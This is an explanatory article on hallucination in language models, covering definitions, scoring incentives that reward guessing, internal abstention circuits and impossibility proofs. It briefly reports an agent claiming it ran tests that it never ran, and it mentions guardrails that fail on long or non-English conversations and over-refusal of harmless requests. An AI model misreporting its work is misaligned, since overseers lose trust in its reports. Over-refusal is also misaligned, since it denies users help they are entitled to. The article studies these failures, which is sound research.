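# Hallucination, unreliable answers and failing guardrails in deployed language models

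## What language models do and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models, and so do many search pages, coding tools and customer-service lines. Their answers are fluent and often right, but the models also fail in ways that older software did not. A model may produce a confidently worded falsehood, answer the same question differently when it is reworded, or produce material that its developer has forbidden. The first of these is usually called a *hallucination*. Researchers have not agreed on what the word covers, so the same answer can count as a hallucination in one test and as a success in another.

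### From next-word prediction to a finished product

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

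The software sometimes picks a token other than the most likely one. A setting called temperature controls how often this happens, which is one reason asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

Before training, the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its predictions) are random. During *pretraining*, an algorithm has the model predict each next token in a huge collection of text and adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually followed more probable. This lowers the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The model picks up facts in the process, because it can't reliably continue "the capital of France is" unless its parameters somehow encode the answer. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no statement in this text is labeled true or false. The model receives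 only examples of fluent language. It can learn spelling from them because spelling follows patterns, but there is no pattern from which it could work out a stranger's birthday.

A pretrained model continues text, and *post-training* teaches it to behave like an assistant. Developers first train the model on example conversations, then have it produce many answers. People, other models or automatic checks help score these answers, and developers adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Post-training affects the tone of the model's answers, which requests it refuses, and how often it *abstains* by declining to answer or saying "I don't know".

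A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so on its own it has no access to later events or to a company's private files. *Retrieval* partly fills this gap: software searches the web or a document store for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model predicts an answer from the question and the passages. This helps with recent and specialised facts, but it also introduces a new kind of error, because the answer can differ from what the passages say.

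The company that deploys a model builds a product around it. The company writes standing instructions that the user usually does not see, chooses the sources for retrieval, adds filters, and decides whether answers carry links or warnings. It may also connect tools that let the model run code, send messages or click buttons; a model with such tools is called an *agent*. A chatbot's wrong answer may therefore come from the model's parameters, a bad web page or an instruction from the product team, and the user cannot tell which from the answer alone.

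### The definition, and how strict to make it

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI similarly defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of their co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates when they asked for his birthday.

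The definition covers only statements that can be true or false, so a clumsy sentence or a dull poem is not a hallucination. A statement may be "false or unsupported" when compared with the world or with a document that the user supplied. The phrase "presents as fact" excludes answers that come with an honest warning that they may be wrong.

That last exclusion is the contested one. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to reserve the word for answers that are both confident and incorrect, and they call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. This excludes both "I don't know" and "I am not sure, but maybe". Their practical reason is that an expression of doubt gives readers a cue to check the answer, which a flat assertion lacks. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) makes a similar point about the reader. Most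 classifications compare a text only with a reference, so a hedged invention that the user notices and discounts gets the same label as a confident one that the user acts on. The harm depends on *reliance*, which means acting on a model's answer, whether or not anyone has checked it.

Much of the research literature does not make this distinction. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept separate, but only four said their own work had done so. The survey was small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad review, defines hallucination more loosely, as unfaithful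 information "that is not fully grounded or verifiable". That definition can include hedged answers and true statements that nobody can trace to a source.

A *hallucination rate* is the share of outputs that are false. To interpret it, readers need to know the denominator, which may be all questions, all claims, all responses or only the answers that were not correct. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent of them are right. A poorly informed model can still be well calibrated if its confidence is low where its answers are bad.

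### Factuality, faithfulness and the BBC's journalists

*Factuality* is whether an answer agrees with the world, and *faithfulness* is whether it agrees with a document or other source that the model received. An answer can have one without the other, because a source can be wrong and can leave out true statements.

The distinction predates chatbots. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term in language processing to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Most of the current vocabulary came from later research on automatic summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, collected five one-sentence summaries for each of 500 BBC news articles, four from computer systems and one from the journalist who wrote the article.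 Three trained annotators compared every summary with its article and marked the words that the article did not support.

They sorted the unsupported words into two classes. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material from the source. For example, one article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely rival, but a system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". An *extrinsic* hallucination adds material from outside the source. Another system dated the election to 2016, a year the article never mentioned. Later surveys made the definitions more precise, and now an intrinsic hallucination usually means one that contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that can't be verified from it.

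The added year was correct. Maynez and colleagues called such a case a "factual hallucination" because they counted any information not supported by the article as a hallucination, even if it was true. They were willing to accept true additions that improved a summary, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also says that such additions might improve one. In a summary of a contract or a patient's record, a reader would probably want no additions, true or not.

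In their results, between 73 and 79 per cent of the machine summaries contained at least one hallucination, as did 76.9 per cent of the journalists' sentences. The BBC's summaries were the opening lines of the articles, and the journalists had included things they knew but did not repeat further down. On faithfulness alone, the journalists scored slightly worse than the best program of 2020. But more than 90 per cent of the machines' extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, whereas the journalists' additions were presumably correct (the annotators did not check them). The systems are long obsolete, but every hallucination rate published since also depends on whether it measures faithfulness to the source or factual accuracy.

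### Mistakes, old news, lies and flattery

Not every model failure is a hallucination. Liu and colleagues distinguish misrepresenting the world from planning badly. An agent that reads a web page correctly but takes a needlessly long route through it has made a planning error. One that reads the page correctly but disregards its instructions has made a different kind of error. Neither agent has stated anything false. A wrong sum in a confident sentence is harder to classify. Most people would call it a mistake, and under OpenAI's wording it is also a hallucination.

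An outdated answer was once true. A model that names last year's minister as the current one may be repeating its training text accurately, but the answer is now false and misleads a reader who trusts it as badly as an invention would. Whether it counts as an error depends on whether it is checked against the world today or against the training text. Both standards are in use, and HalluLens, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues discuss, judges models against their pretraining data. Outdated answers also differ from pure inventions in their cause and in their obvious remedy, which is to supply newer documents.

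A liar believes one thing and says another. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper on language models, says the liar "must know or believe what is true in order to conceal it". A hallucination requires neither such a belief nor an intention to deceive, because it is defined by the statement and how the model presents it.

*Sycophancy* is agreement with the user at the expense of the truth. It partly overlaps with hallucination. If a user insists that a drug is safe in pregnancy and the model agrees, the answer may be a falsehood presented as fact, and so also a hallucination. But when a model praises a user's weak business plan, there may be no factual claim to check. One can test whether the user's opinion caused an answer by asking the question again with the opposite opinion attached and seeing whether the answer reverses.

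### The quarrel over the word

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there. A language model does not perceive in that sense, and critics have objected that the metaphor makes the model sound like an observer who has briefly misperceived the facts.

The best-known alternative is *bullshit*, which the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 is the right word. They took the term from Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether a statement is true. They distinguished a hard form, in which speakers intend to mislead the audience about their aims, from a soft form, which requires only indifference to the truth. They held that ChatGPT produces at least the soft form. True statements can also be bullshit. Frankfurt wrote that "bullshit need not be false", in a passage reproduced in *ChatGPT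 is bullshit*, a Language Log post about the paper. The word therefore describes how a statement came about and doesn't help sort right answers from wrong ones.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) classes as bullshit some bad answers that a check for falsehood would miss. The forms it lists include empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means using true statements to give a false impression. For example, a product description can mislead the buyer even if every sentence in it is accurate.

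Several replies dispute that indifference to truth is built into the technology. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, grants that models can answer factual questions without first assessing whether the answer is true, but argues that they need not do so if they have appropriate guardrails. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) offers a more mechanical explanation than indifference, arguing that the relevant facts have no way to affect how the text is produced or corrected. This explanation is useful because it predicts which repairs will help with which errors. Retrieval, for example, gives a model access to records, but it does not supply an experiment or the kind of correction that a coding agent gets when its code fails to run. Routledge, in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, calls for concepts that address particular kinds of bad output instead of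 a blanket moral judgement.

OpenAI's account suggests that "indifference" is also too strong a word for models that have gone through post-training, because developers grade their answers for correctness. That grading does penalise wrong answers, but the penalty is badly designed. OpenAI's complaint is that a wrong answer and an abstention usually both score zero, which favours guessing.

*Confabulation* is arguably a more accurate term than *hallucination*. Clinicians use it when patients, often with brain damage, fill gaps in memory with false accounts without intending to deceive. Applied to language models, it describes how they fill gaps with false statements in an equally confident tone, without implying false perception. Kim and colleagues accept the clinical parallel but think it covers only errors that persist however one rephrases the question. They also cite a study in which about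 40 per cent of researchers preferred the term *fabrication*.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucinating", "confabulating" and "bullshitting" as metaphors for chatbot errors. All three are things that minds do, and Pantsar and Fabry argue that none of the metaphors helps anyone understand why a chatbot gets a fact wrong. *The Polite Liar* argues that there can be "bullshit without bullshitter" if the term names a way of producing assertions that is rewarded for being convincing and not for being accurate. The other words can be defended in the same way, but they then lose their explanatory force. "Hallucination" can label a kind of output, but it doesn't explain how the output arose. Liu and colleagues think that any attempt to ban the word now is unrealistic, and they are probably right.

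### HalluWorld's attempt at one definition

If the trouble is that researchers don't state their standards for hallucination, one remedy is to have them do so, as Liu and colleagues propose. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) turns this proposal into a test. It starts from an example in which a user gives a model the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who works on factual questions would call it correct.

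Their definition has four ingredients:

- a *reference world* W, which fixes what is true for the purpose of the test (a document, a database, a chess position, the state of a computer);
- a *view* V, the part of that world that the model can observe;
- a *conflict policy* P, which settles which source prevails when two disagree;
- a set of claims C(y), which the evaluator extracts from the model's output y.

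For an input x, a truth function T then assigns each claim c one of three values, true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if at least one claim is false:

y hallucinates ⇔ there is a c in C(y) with T(x, c) = false

In the Holmes example the quarrel disappears once somebody says whether the supplied sentence or the real world prevails.

HalluWorld applies this to three settings in which a computer can determine the truth without human judges: small grid-shaped game worlds, chess positions, and records of agents at work on a Linux machine. Researchers can hold the world fixed and change what the model observes. For instance, an agent looking for a configuration file might answer correctly from a full directory listing, invent a path when the listing is partial, and give a different wrong path when an old log contradicts the listing. Combining all three outcomes into a single hallucination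 rate would hide the cause of the errors. In the grid-world tests, the strongest models rarely misread a value in plain view but failed far more often when they had to work out what would happen next.

The definition has weaknesses, and its authors admit some of them. Outside games and databases, nobody has a complete reference world, so the evaluator has to use something bounded, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. The choice of conflict policy can be a matter of opinion, and someone must decide how to break an answer into claims.

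The value "unknown" causes a larger problem. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives Freedonia, the invented country of a Marx Brothers film, a capital and a population of two million. The retrieved document says that Freedonia has no real capital, so the first claim is false. The document gives no population, so the second claim is unknown, and an unknown claim does not make an output a hallucination. The older faithfulness test would count the population figure as a hallucination because no source supports it. Unless the evaluator adds a rule that the reference is complete, the newer definition will miss much of what users complain about, because it allows invented details that the reference doesn't mention.

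The formula also covers cases that Liu and colleagues say they mean to exclude. These are incentive errors, in which training has pushed a model to sound certain where its internal signals are uncertain. Because the formula depends only on the claims in the output, it counts such an error as a hallucination whenever the claim is false.

### Five hard cases

The definitions agree about Kalai's birthday. They part company in the cases below. Each entry says whether the case counts.

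| Case | Unfaithful to a given source (Maynez and colleagues) | Confident and false about the world (OpenAI; Kim and colleagues) | False in a stated reference world (Liu and colleagues) | Bullshit in Frankfurt's sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lucky guess that is true | Yes, if there is a source and it lacks the fact | No | No | Yes |
| A faithful summary of a false document | No | Yes, if it asserts the content as fact | No if the document is the reference, yes if the world is | Depends on whether anything in the process bears on truth |
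| A real finding with an invented citation | Yes, if the sources supplied lack the citation | Yes for the citation, no for the finding | Yes, if the reference can show the citation to be false | Yes for the citation |
| Fiction that the user asked for | Does not apply without a source | No | No, unless the story contradicts its own facts | No, since nobody offers it as true |
| An agent that reports work it did not do | Yes, if the log is the source | Yes | Yes | Possibly; it may also be a lie |

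In an example from OpenAI, a model with no information about someone's birthday answers "September 10", a guess with a one in 365 chance of being right. If the guess is right, any test based only on the output counts it as a success, though the same procedure would have failed for nearly every other person. Frankfurt's concept covers this case because it concerns how the answer was produced. A count of false answers therefore understates how often a model guesses, especially on questions with few possible answers, where guesses are more often right.

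When a source document is wrong, a summary of it can still be true if it attributes the claim to the document. If a report wrongly gives a company's revenue as two billion dollars, "The report puts revenue at two billion dollars" is true, but "Revenue was two billion dollars" is false. A test of faithfulness will not detect this error, because it only compares the summary with the document.

Whether the invented citation counts as an error depends on how the evaluator scores the answer. An evaluator who splits the answer into claims will mark the finding correct and the citation wrong. One who compares a short answer with a single correct one, as Kim and colleagues do in their experiments, will mark the answer correct without checking the citation. This second method misses the error that matters to a reader who wanted to use the citation to check the finding. If the reference world has no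 full catalogue of publications, the evaluator can only mark the citation "unknown".

Fiction that a user requests is not hallucination under the present definition, because the story does not present its untrue sentences as fact. Earlier uses of the term could include fiction. Maynez and colleagues wrote in 2020 that open-ended text generation "requires the model to hallucinate", and they did not mean this as criticism. A story can still contradict itself, for example if the detective's brother dies in one chapter and telephones in the next. This is an error when the story is checked against a reference world made of its earlier pages.

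Agents are the most awkward case. Liu and colleagues describe a web agent instructed to click a "Submit" button on a page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent says it will click Submit, which implies that the button exists, so it has hallucinated the state of the page. Another agent might write "I ran the tests and they passed" when it ran none. All the output-based definitions count this as a hallucination because the sentence is false and contradicts the log. But an investigator cannot tell from that statement alone whether the model lost track of its own actions or whether training had rewarded reports of success, and would need evidence from the training or from the model's internal states.

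### False, unstable and forbidden answers

*Robustness* means keeping the same quality of behaviour when the wording, conversation length, language or setting changes. A *guardrail* is any trained behaviour, filter or product rule meant to stop harmful output. Evaluators detect the three failures through different comparisons. They compare an answer with the facts or a source to see whether it is false, with the model's answers to equivalently worded questions to see whether it is unstable, and with the developer's rules to see whether it is forbidden.

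An answer can fail one comparison and pass the others. If a model repeats a popular misconception every time, however the question is worded, its answer is false but stable. Accurate instructions for making a poison are true and may be stable, but a guardrail should have stopped them. Guardrails can also make the opposite error, called *over-refusal*, in which the model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, because it resembles a harmful one.

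False and unstable answers overlap, and Kim and colleagues measured how much in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They took factual questions that the models had answered wrongly and asked them again, using about ten paraphrases, several forms of instruction and several temperature settings. In 62 per cent of cases, at least one variant produced the correct answer. They call these errors *semantic illusions*, by analogy with people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's. In 36 per cent of cases, no variant helped, and they call these errors confabulations. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4 per cent and expressions of uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 per cent.

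Requiring only one correct variant is a lenient test, and some of those correct answers may have been luck. The model answered the typical semantic illusion correctly in only 13 to 17 per cent of 30 paraphrases, so a user who tries one other wording will usually still get a wrong answer. The split is still useful because an error that some rewording corrects suggests that the model already holds the information. If no rewording works, the model may need a document that supplies it.

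Instability also affects guardrails. A model may refuse a dangerous request on the first turn and comply on the fortieth, or refuse in English and comply in another language. Such an answer breaks the developer's rules and results from a lack of robustness, but it may be entirely true.

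## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

When Kim and colleagues invited two small models to say "I don't know", most of the errors that no rewording could correct disappeared. The models could abstain, but by default they answered. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) offer the most developed explanation of why models guess in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which OpenAI first released as a preprint in September 2025. They argue that pretraining produces plausible falsehoods for statistical reasons, even when the training text contains none. Post-training could correct this, but the tests developers use to compare models usually give a higher score to a model that guesses than to one that says it does not know.

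### Writing valid text and recognising it

Some hallucinations repeat false statements from the training text. Kalai and colleagues look for other causes by assuming error-free training text and asking what a model would still get wrong.

They compare writing with a sorting task called Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives a pile of texts and labels each one valid or an error. Half of the pile comes from the same source as the training text, and the other half consists of plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every text. It labels a text valid if the probability exceeds a threshold and an error if it does not. A model that sorts badly must also write errors, and the share of errors in its writing is at least about twice the share of the pile that it mislabels:

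err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- *err* is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- *err_iiv* is the share of the pile that the model mislabels when the threshold is 1/|E|.
- *|V|/|E|* is the number of valid texts divided by the number of plausible errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- *δ* measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes texts that it rates above the threshold and how often those texts occur in real writing.

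The factor of two arises because each kind of text makes up half the pile. If the model rates a false text above the threshold, that text makes up at most 1/(2|E|) of the pile but more than 1/|E| of what the model writes, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the sorting errors. The model can also rate valid texts too low. Suppose low-rated texts make up 30 per cent of real writing, and so 15 per cent of the pile. A calibrated model will also write low-rated texts 30 per cent of the time. Few of those can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each low-rated one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of the 30 per cent must be errors.

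For example, suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, and real answers to the question always give a date. A model with no information about the birthday spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. This label is wrong for the true date, which makes up half the examples being classified, so err_iiv is one half. There are two valid responses (the true date and "I don't know") and 364 errors, and δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 per cent. The model's real error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent.

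A model that always responds "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound permits this because δ rises to 1, since the model always writes something that the real answers never contain. Under the theorem, a model can therefore avoid errors, but only by departing from the text it learned to predict.

Pretraining pushes in the other direction. If a model produced the texts it rates as likely more or less often than they occur in real writing, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such simple improvements. OpenAI's preprint reproduces measurements of GPT-4, a model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions. The model's confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

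In this argument, calibration means that the model's output matches real text, as measured by δ, rather than that its confidence matches how often it is right. An assistant that abstains whenever it is less than 75 per cent confident may have a large δ even if its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly. The claim that calibration leads to hallucination therefore applies only to a model that keeps imitating its training text.

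### Birthdays, capitals and facts that appear once

Most training text contains some facts many times and others once. Einstein's birthday appears often, while a private person's may appear only in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will face a question whose answer it never saw, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20 per cent.

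The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20 per cent of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated pretrained model supplies dates for these people as readily as real writing does, and nearly all of those dates are wrong. It should therefore get at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions wrong. The once-seen birthdays are used to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training text, and the theorem does not imply that the model gets the once-seen ones wrong.

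The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr, the *singleton rate*, is the number of questions answered exactly once in them, divided by N. |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20 per cent, the two middle terms reduce the minimum by about one percentage point, leaving about 19 per cent before miscalibration is subtracted. With only a million examples, they reduce it by more than 12 points, to below 8 per cent. The minimum of about 20 per cent therefore applies only to very large collections of text. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so no one could derive a much higher minimum from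 the same assumptions. They report that experiments by Miao and Kearns, published in 2026, largely support the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

An earlier version of the theorem shows why a model that predicts text well can still make false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a model that composes such posts from nothing will produce sentences that look like real ones and are almost all false. If half of the real posts of this kind occur exactly once in the training text, a calibrated model should invent about half of those it writes.

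By contrast, nearly all country capitals appear many times in any large body of text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound gives no minimum error rate. That does not guarantee correct answers, but pretraining gives the model no statistical reason to get capitals wrong, and in practice models rarely do.

Invented references to books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, but they are harder to explain with this theory. Authors publicise their work, so a title usually appears on web pages, in indexes and in other papers, and the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may also invent references because they have too little capacity to store every title alongside everything else they encode. They also suggest that looking titles up in a database would help, even a database built only from the training text.

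Some other errors come from a poor fit between the model and the task. OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. The model receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as letters, so it can miscount without lacking any fact. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spells the word and counts one D. Models also make errors on unusual questions and on problems that need too much computation, and they copy false statements from their training text.

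### How scoring rewards a guess

Developers use post-training partly to stop models from guessing, so pretraining alone cannot explain why finished assistants still guess. Many techniques reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers then judge the results by accuracy, the share of all questions a model answers correctly, and that this measure discourages models from saying they do not know.

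Under accuracy scoring, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average if it answers and zero if it says "I don't know". However unsure the model is, its best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. The preprint compares this to a school exam in which students fill in every blank because a blank earns nothing.

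Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, a faulty repair and an admission of failure get the same mark. The exception, WildBench, uses another model to grade answers to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could still score only three or four because it does not help the user, while a passable answer with factual errors could score five or six.

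The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is an old one, which is to subtract points for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − L(1 − p)

from answering. This is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 3/4. At 80 per cent confidence the expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the model should answer. At 60 per cent it is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50 per cent and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90 per cent. (OpenAI's preprint pairs the 75 per cent threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

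The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, which Kalai and colleagues call an *open rubric*. No single penalty suits every use, because a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. If the penalty is hidden, a model may lose marks only because its developer assumed a different one. Stating it lets the same model guess when guessing is harmless and decline to answer otherwise. Users rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, though, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use.

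### Two small models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's 2025 post illustrates the incentive with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It compares o4-mini, an older small model, with the small "thinking" version of GPT-5. Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison for the *Nature* paper and got somewhat different figures. They also ran a version that told the models to make a best guess.

| Test | Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
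|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 post | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| | o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| Kalai and colleagues, scoring not stated | GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| | o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| Kalai and colleagues, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| | o4-mini | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

In OpenAI's comparison, o4-mini scores two percentage points higher on accuracy than the newer GPT-5 model, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. When it answers, it is right about 24 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for the GPT-5 model. A penalty of just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put the GPT-5 model ahead.

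The last two rows of the table show that how often GPT-5-mini abstains depends heavily on its instructions. When told to guess, it abstains on hardly any question, its errors rise to the level of o4-mini's, and its accuracy is slightly higher than o4-mini's. Without that instruction, it had abstained on some questions it would have answered correctly and many more it would have answered wrongly.

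Kalai and colleagues also tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a simple safeguard. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy also fell. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 49 to 42 per cent, while its average score with a penalty of 1 for errors rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question stated the scoring, the safeguard improved scores even with no penalty, but in that condition the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

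These experiments show that accuracy scores favour guessing. They do not measure how much these scores caused today's models to guess, because nobody trained otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Developers also choose which scores to pursue. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one, and a company can train to that standard whatever public leaderboards reward.

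### Inside the model

The statistical argument treats the model as a black box. Other researchers look for the components that determine whether a model answers a question or says "I don't know". Earlier studies traced some hallucinations to misfires in circuits that recognise the people or things named in a question. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out to identify the components behind the choice between answering and abstaining, which they say the earlier work had not done.

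A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has *attention heads*, which carry information from one part of the text to another, and a sublayer called an MLP, which transforms the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running total. The final total determines a score for each possible next token.

Nguyen and colleagues read these scores just before the model produces the first word of its reply. They take the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtract the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". The difference is the *commit-abstain margin*, and when it is positive, the model leans towards answering. Because the components' outputs add up, the researchers can work out how much each one raised or lowered the margin. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained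 in 97.6 per cent of cases.

The researchers tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three collections. One collection has questions with no definitive answer. The others include questions whose answer is missing from the supplied passage or whose supporting document had been removed. When an answerable and an unanswerable question were paired at random, the answerable one had the higher margin in favour of answering about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The models' internal states therefore carry information about which questions they cannot answer. Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 to 41 per cent across models.

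To find the responsible components, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP and left the model unchanged. They tuned all the gates together so that the margin rose on answerable questions and fell on unanswerable ones. They repeated the tuning twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. Most gates followed the pressure. The rest belonged to components that mattered for the decision. These components, a median of 5.2 per cent of the total, make up the *commit-abstain circuit*.

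Components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention in later ones. Even when the model abstained, the margin in favour of answering grew through the first 80 per cent of the layers, then fell sharply. When the model answered an unanswerable question, this fall came too late or was too weak.

Interventions mostly support this account. When the researchers moderately amplified the abstention components, wrongful answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent, but wrongful abstentions rose from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent. Even extreme amplification did not eliminate wrongful answers, whereas amplifying the answering components in the same way almost eliminated wrongful abstentions. However, removing the answering components also turned many abstentions into answers, which a simple opposition between the two groups does not explain,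 and made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. The answering components evidently help the model recognise answerable questions as well as making it more likely to answer.

A small separate classifier that reads the circuit's activity was right about whether to answer or abstain 81.4 per cent of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than the margin. This suggests that the model loses some usable information when it adds everything into one total. But the study covers only questions that have no answer or lack the necessary context. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim to explain why a model gets other questions wrong, such as one about a birthday it has forgotten.

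### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several papers claim to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination. They rely on different assumptions, and the weight of each result depends on its assumptions.

Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable, despite the "must" in their paper's title. The theorem assumes error-free documents drawn independently from one unchanging source, with at most one fact in each, and a model that generates text without a question to answer. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that no rule connects them, and that no unseen fact is far more probable than the rest. The most important assumption is that the model is calibrated. Kalai and Vempala expect post-training to reduce hallucination but make models less calibrated, and GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning fits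 that expectation.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a much more general claim. It treats a model as any computer program that always produces an output, with no limit on training data or time. A computable "ground truth" function defines exactly one correct output for every input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong output for at least one input.

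The proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique Georg Cantor introduced to compare infinite sets. It starts with a table that lists models, at every stage of their training, down the side and all possible questions along the top. It defines the correct answer to question 0 as something other than what model 0 outputs, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 outputs, and so on, so every model in the table is wrong at least once. A stronger version makes the correct answer to each question differ from the outputs of all the models listed up to that point, so each model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

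The proof is logically sound, but it constructs the truth to contradict the models. It shows that any model errs in some possible world, but not that our world, with its capitals and birthdays, is such a world, or how often a model will err in it. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, an argument that is most convincing for computations that exceed a model's resources. Their definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless it is the one correct output.

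*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) states in its title a distinction that is central to much of this dispute. A model may be wrong on infinitely many questions, but if hardly anyone ever asks them, its users will seldom see an error. The paper also notes that another impossibility proof, by Banerjee and colleagues, essentially rests on a diagonal argument too. That proof starts from the halting problem, the finding that no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop.

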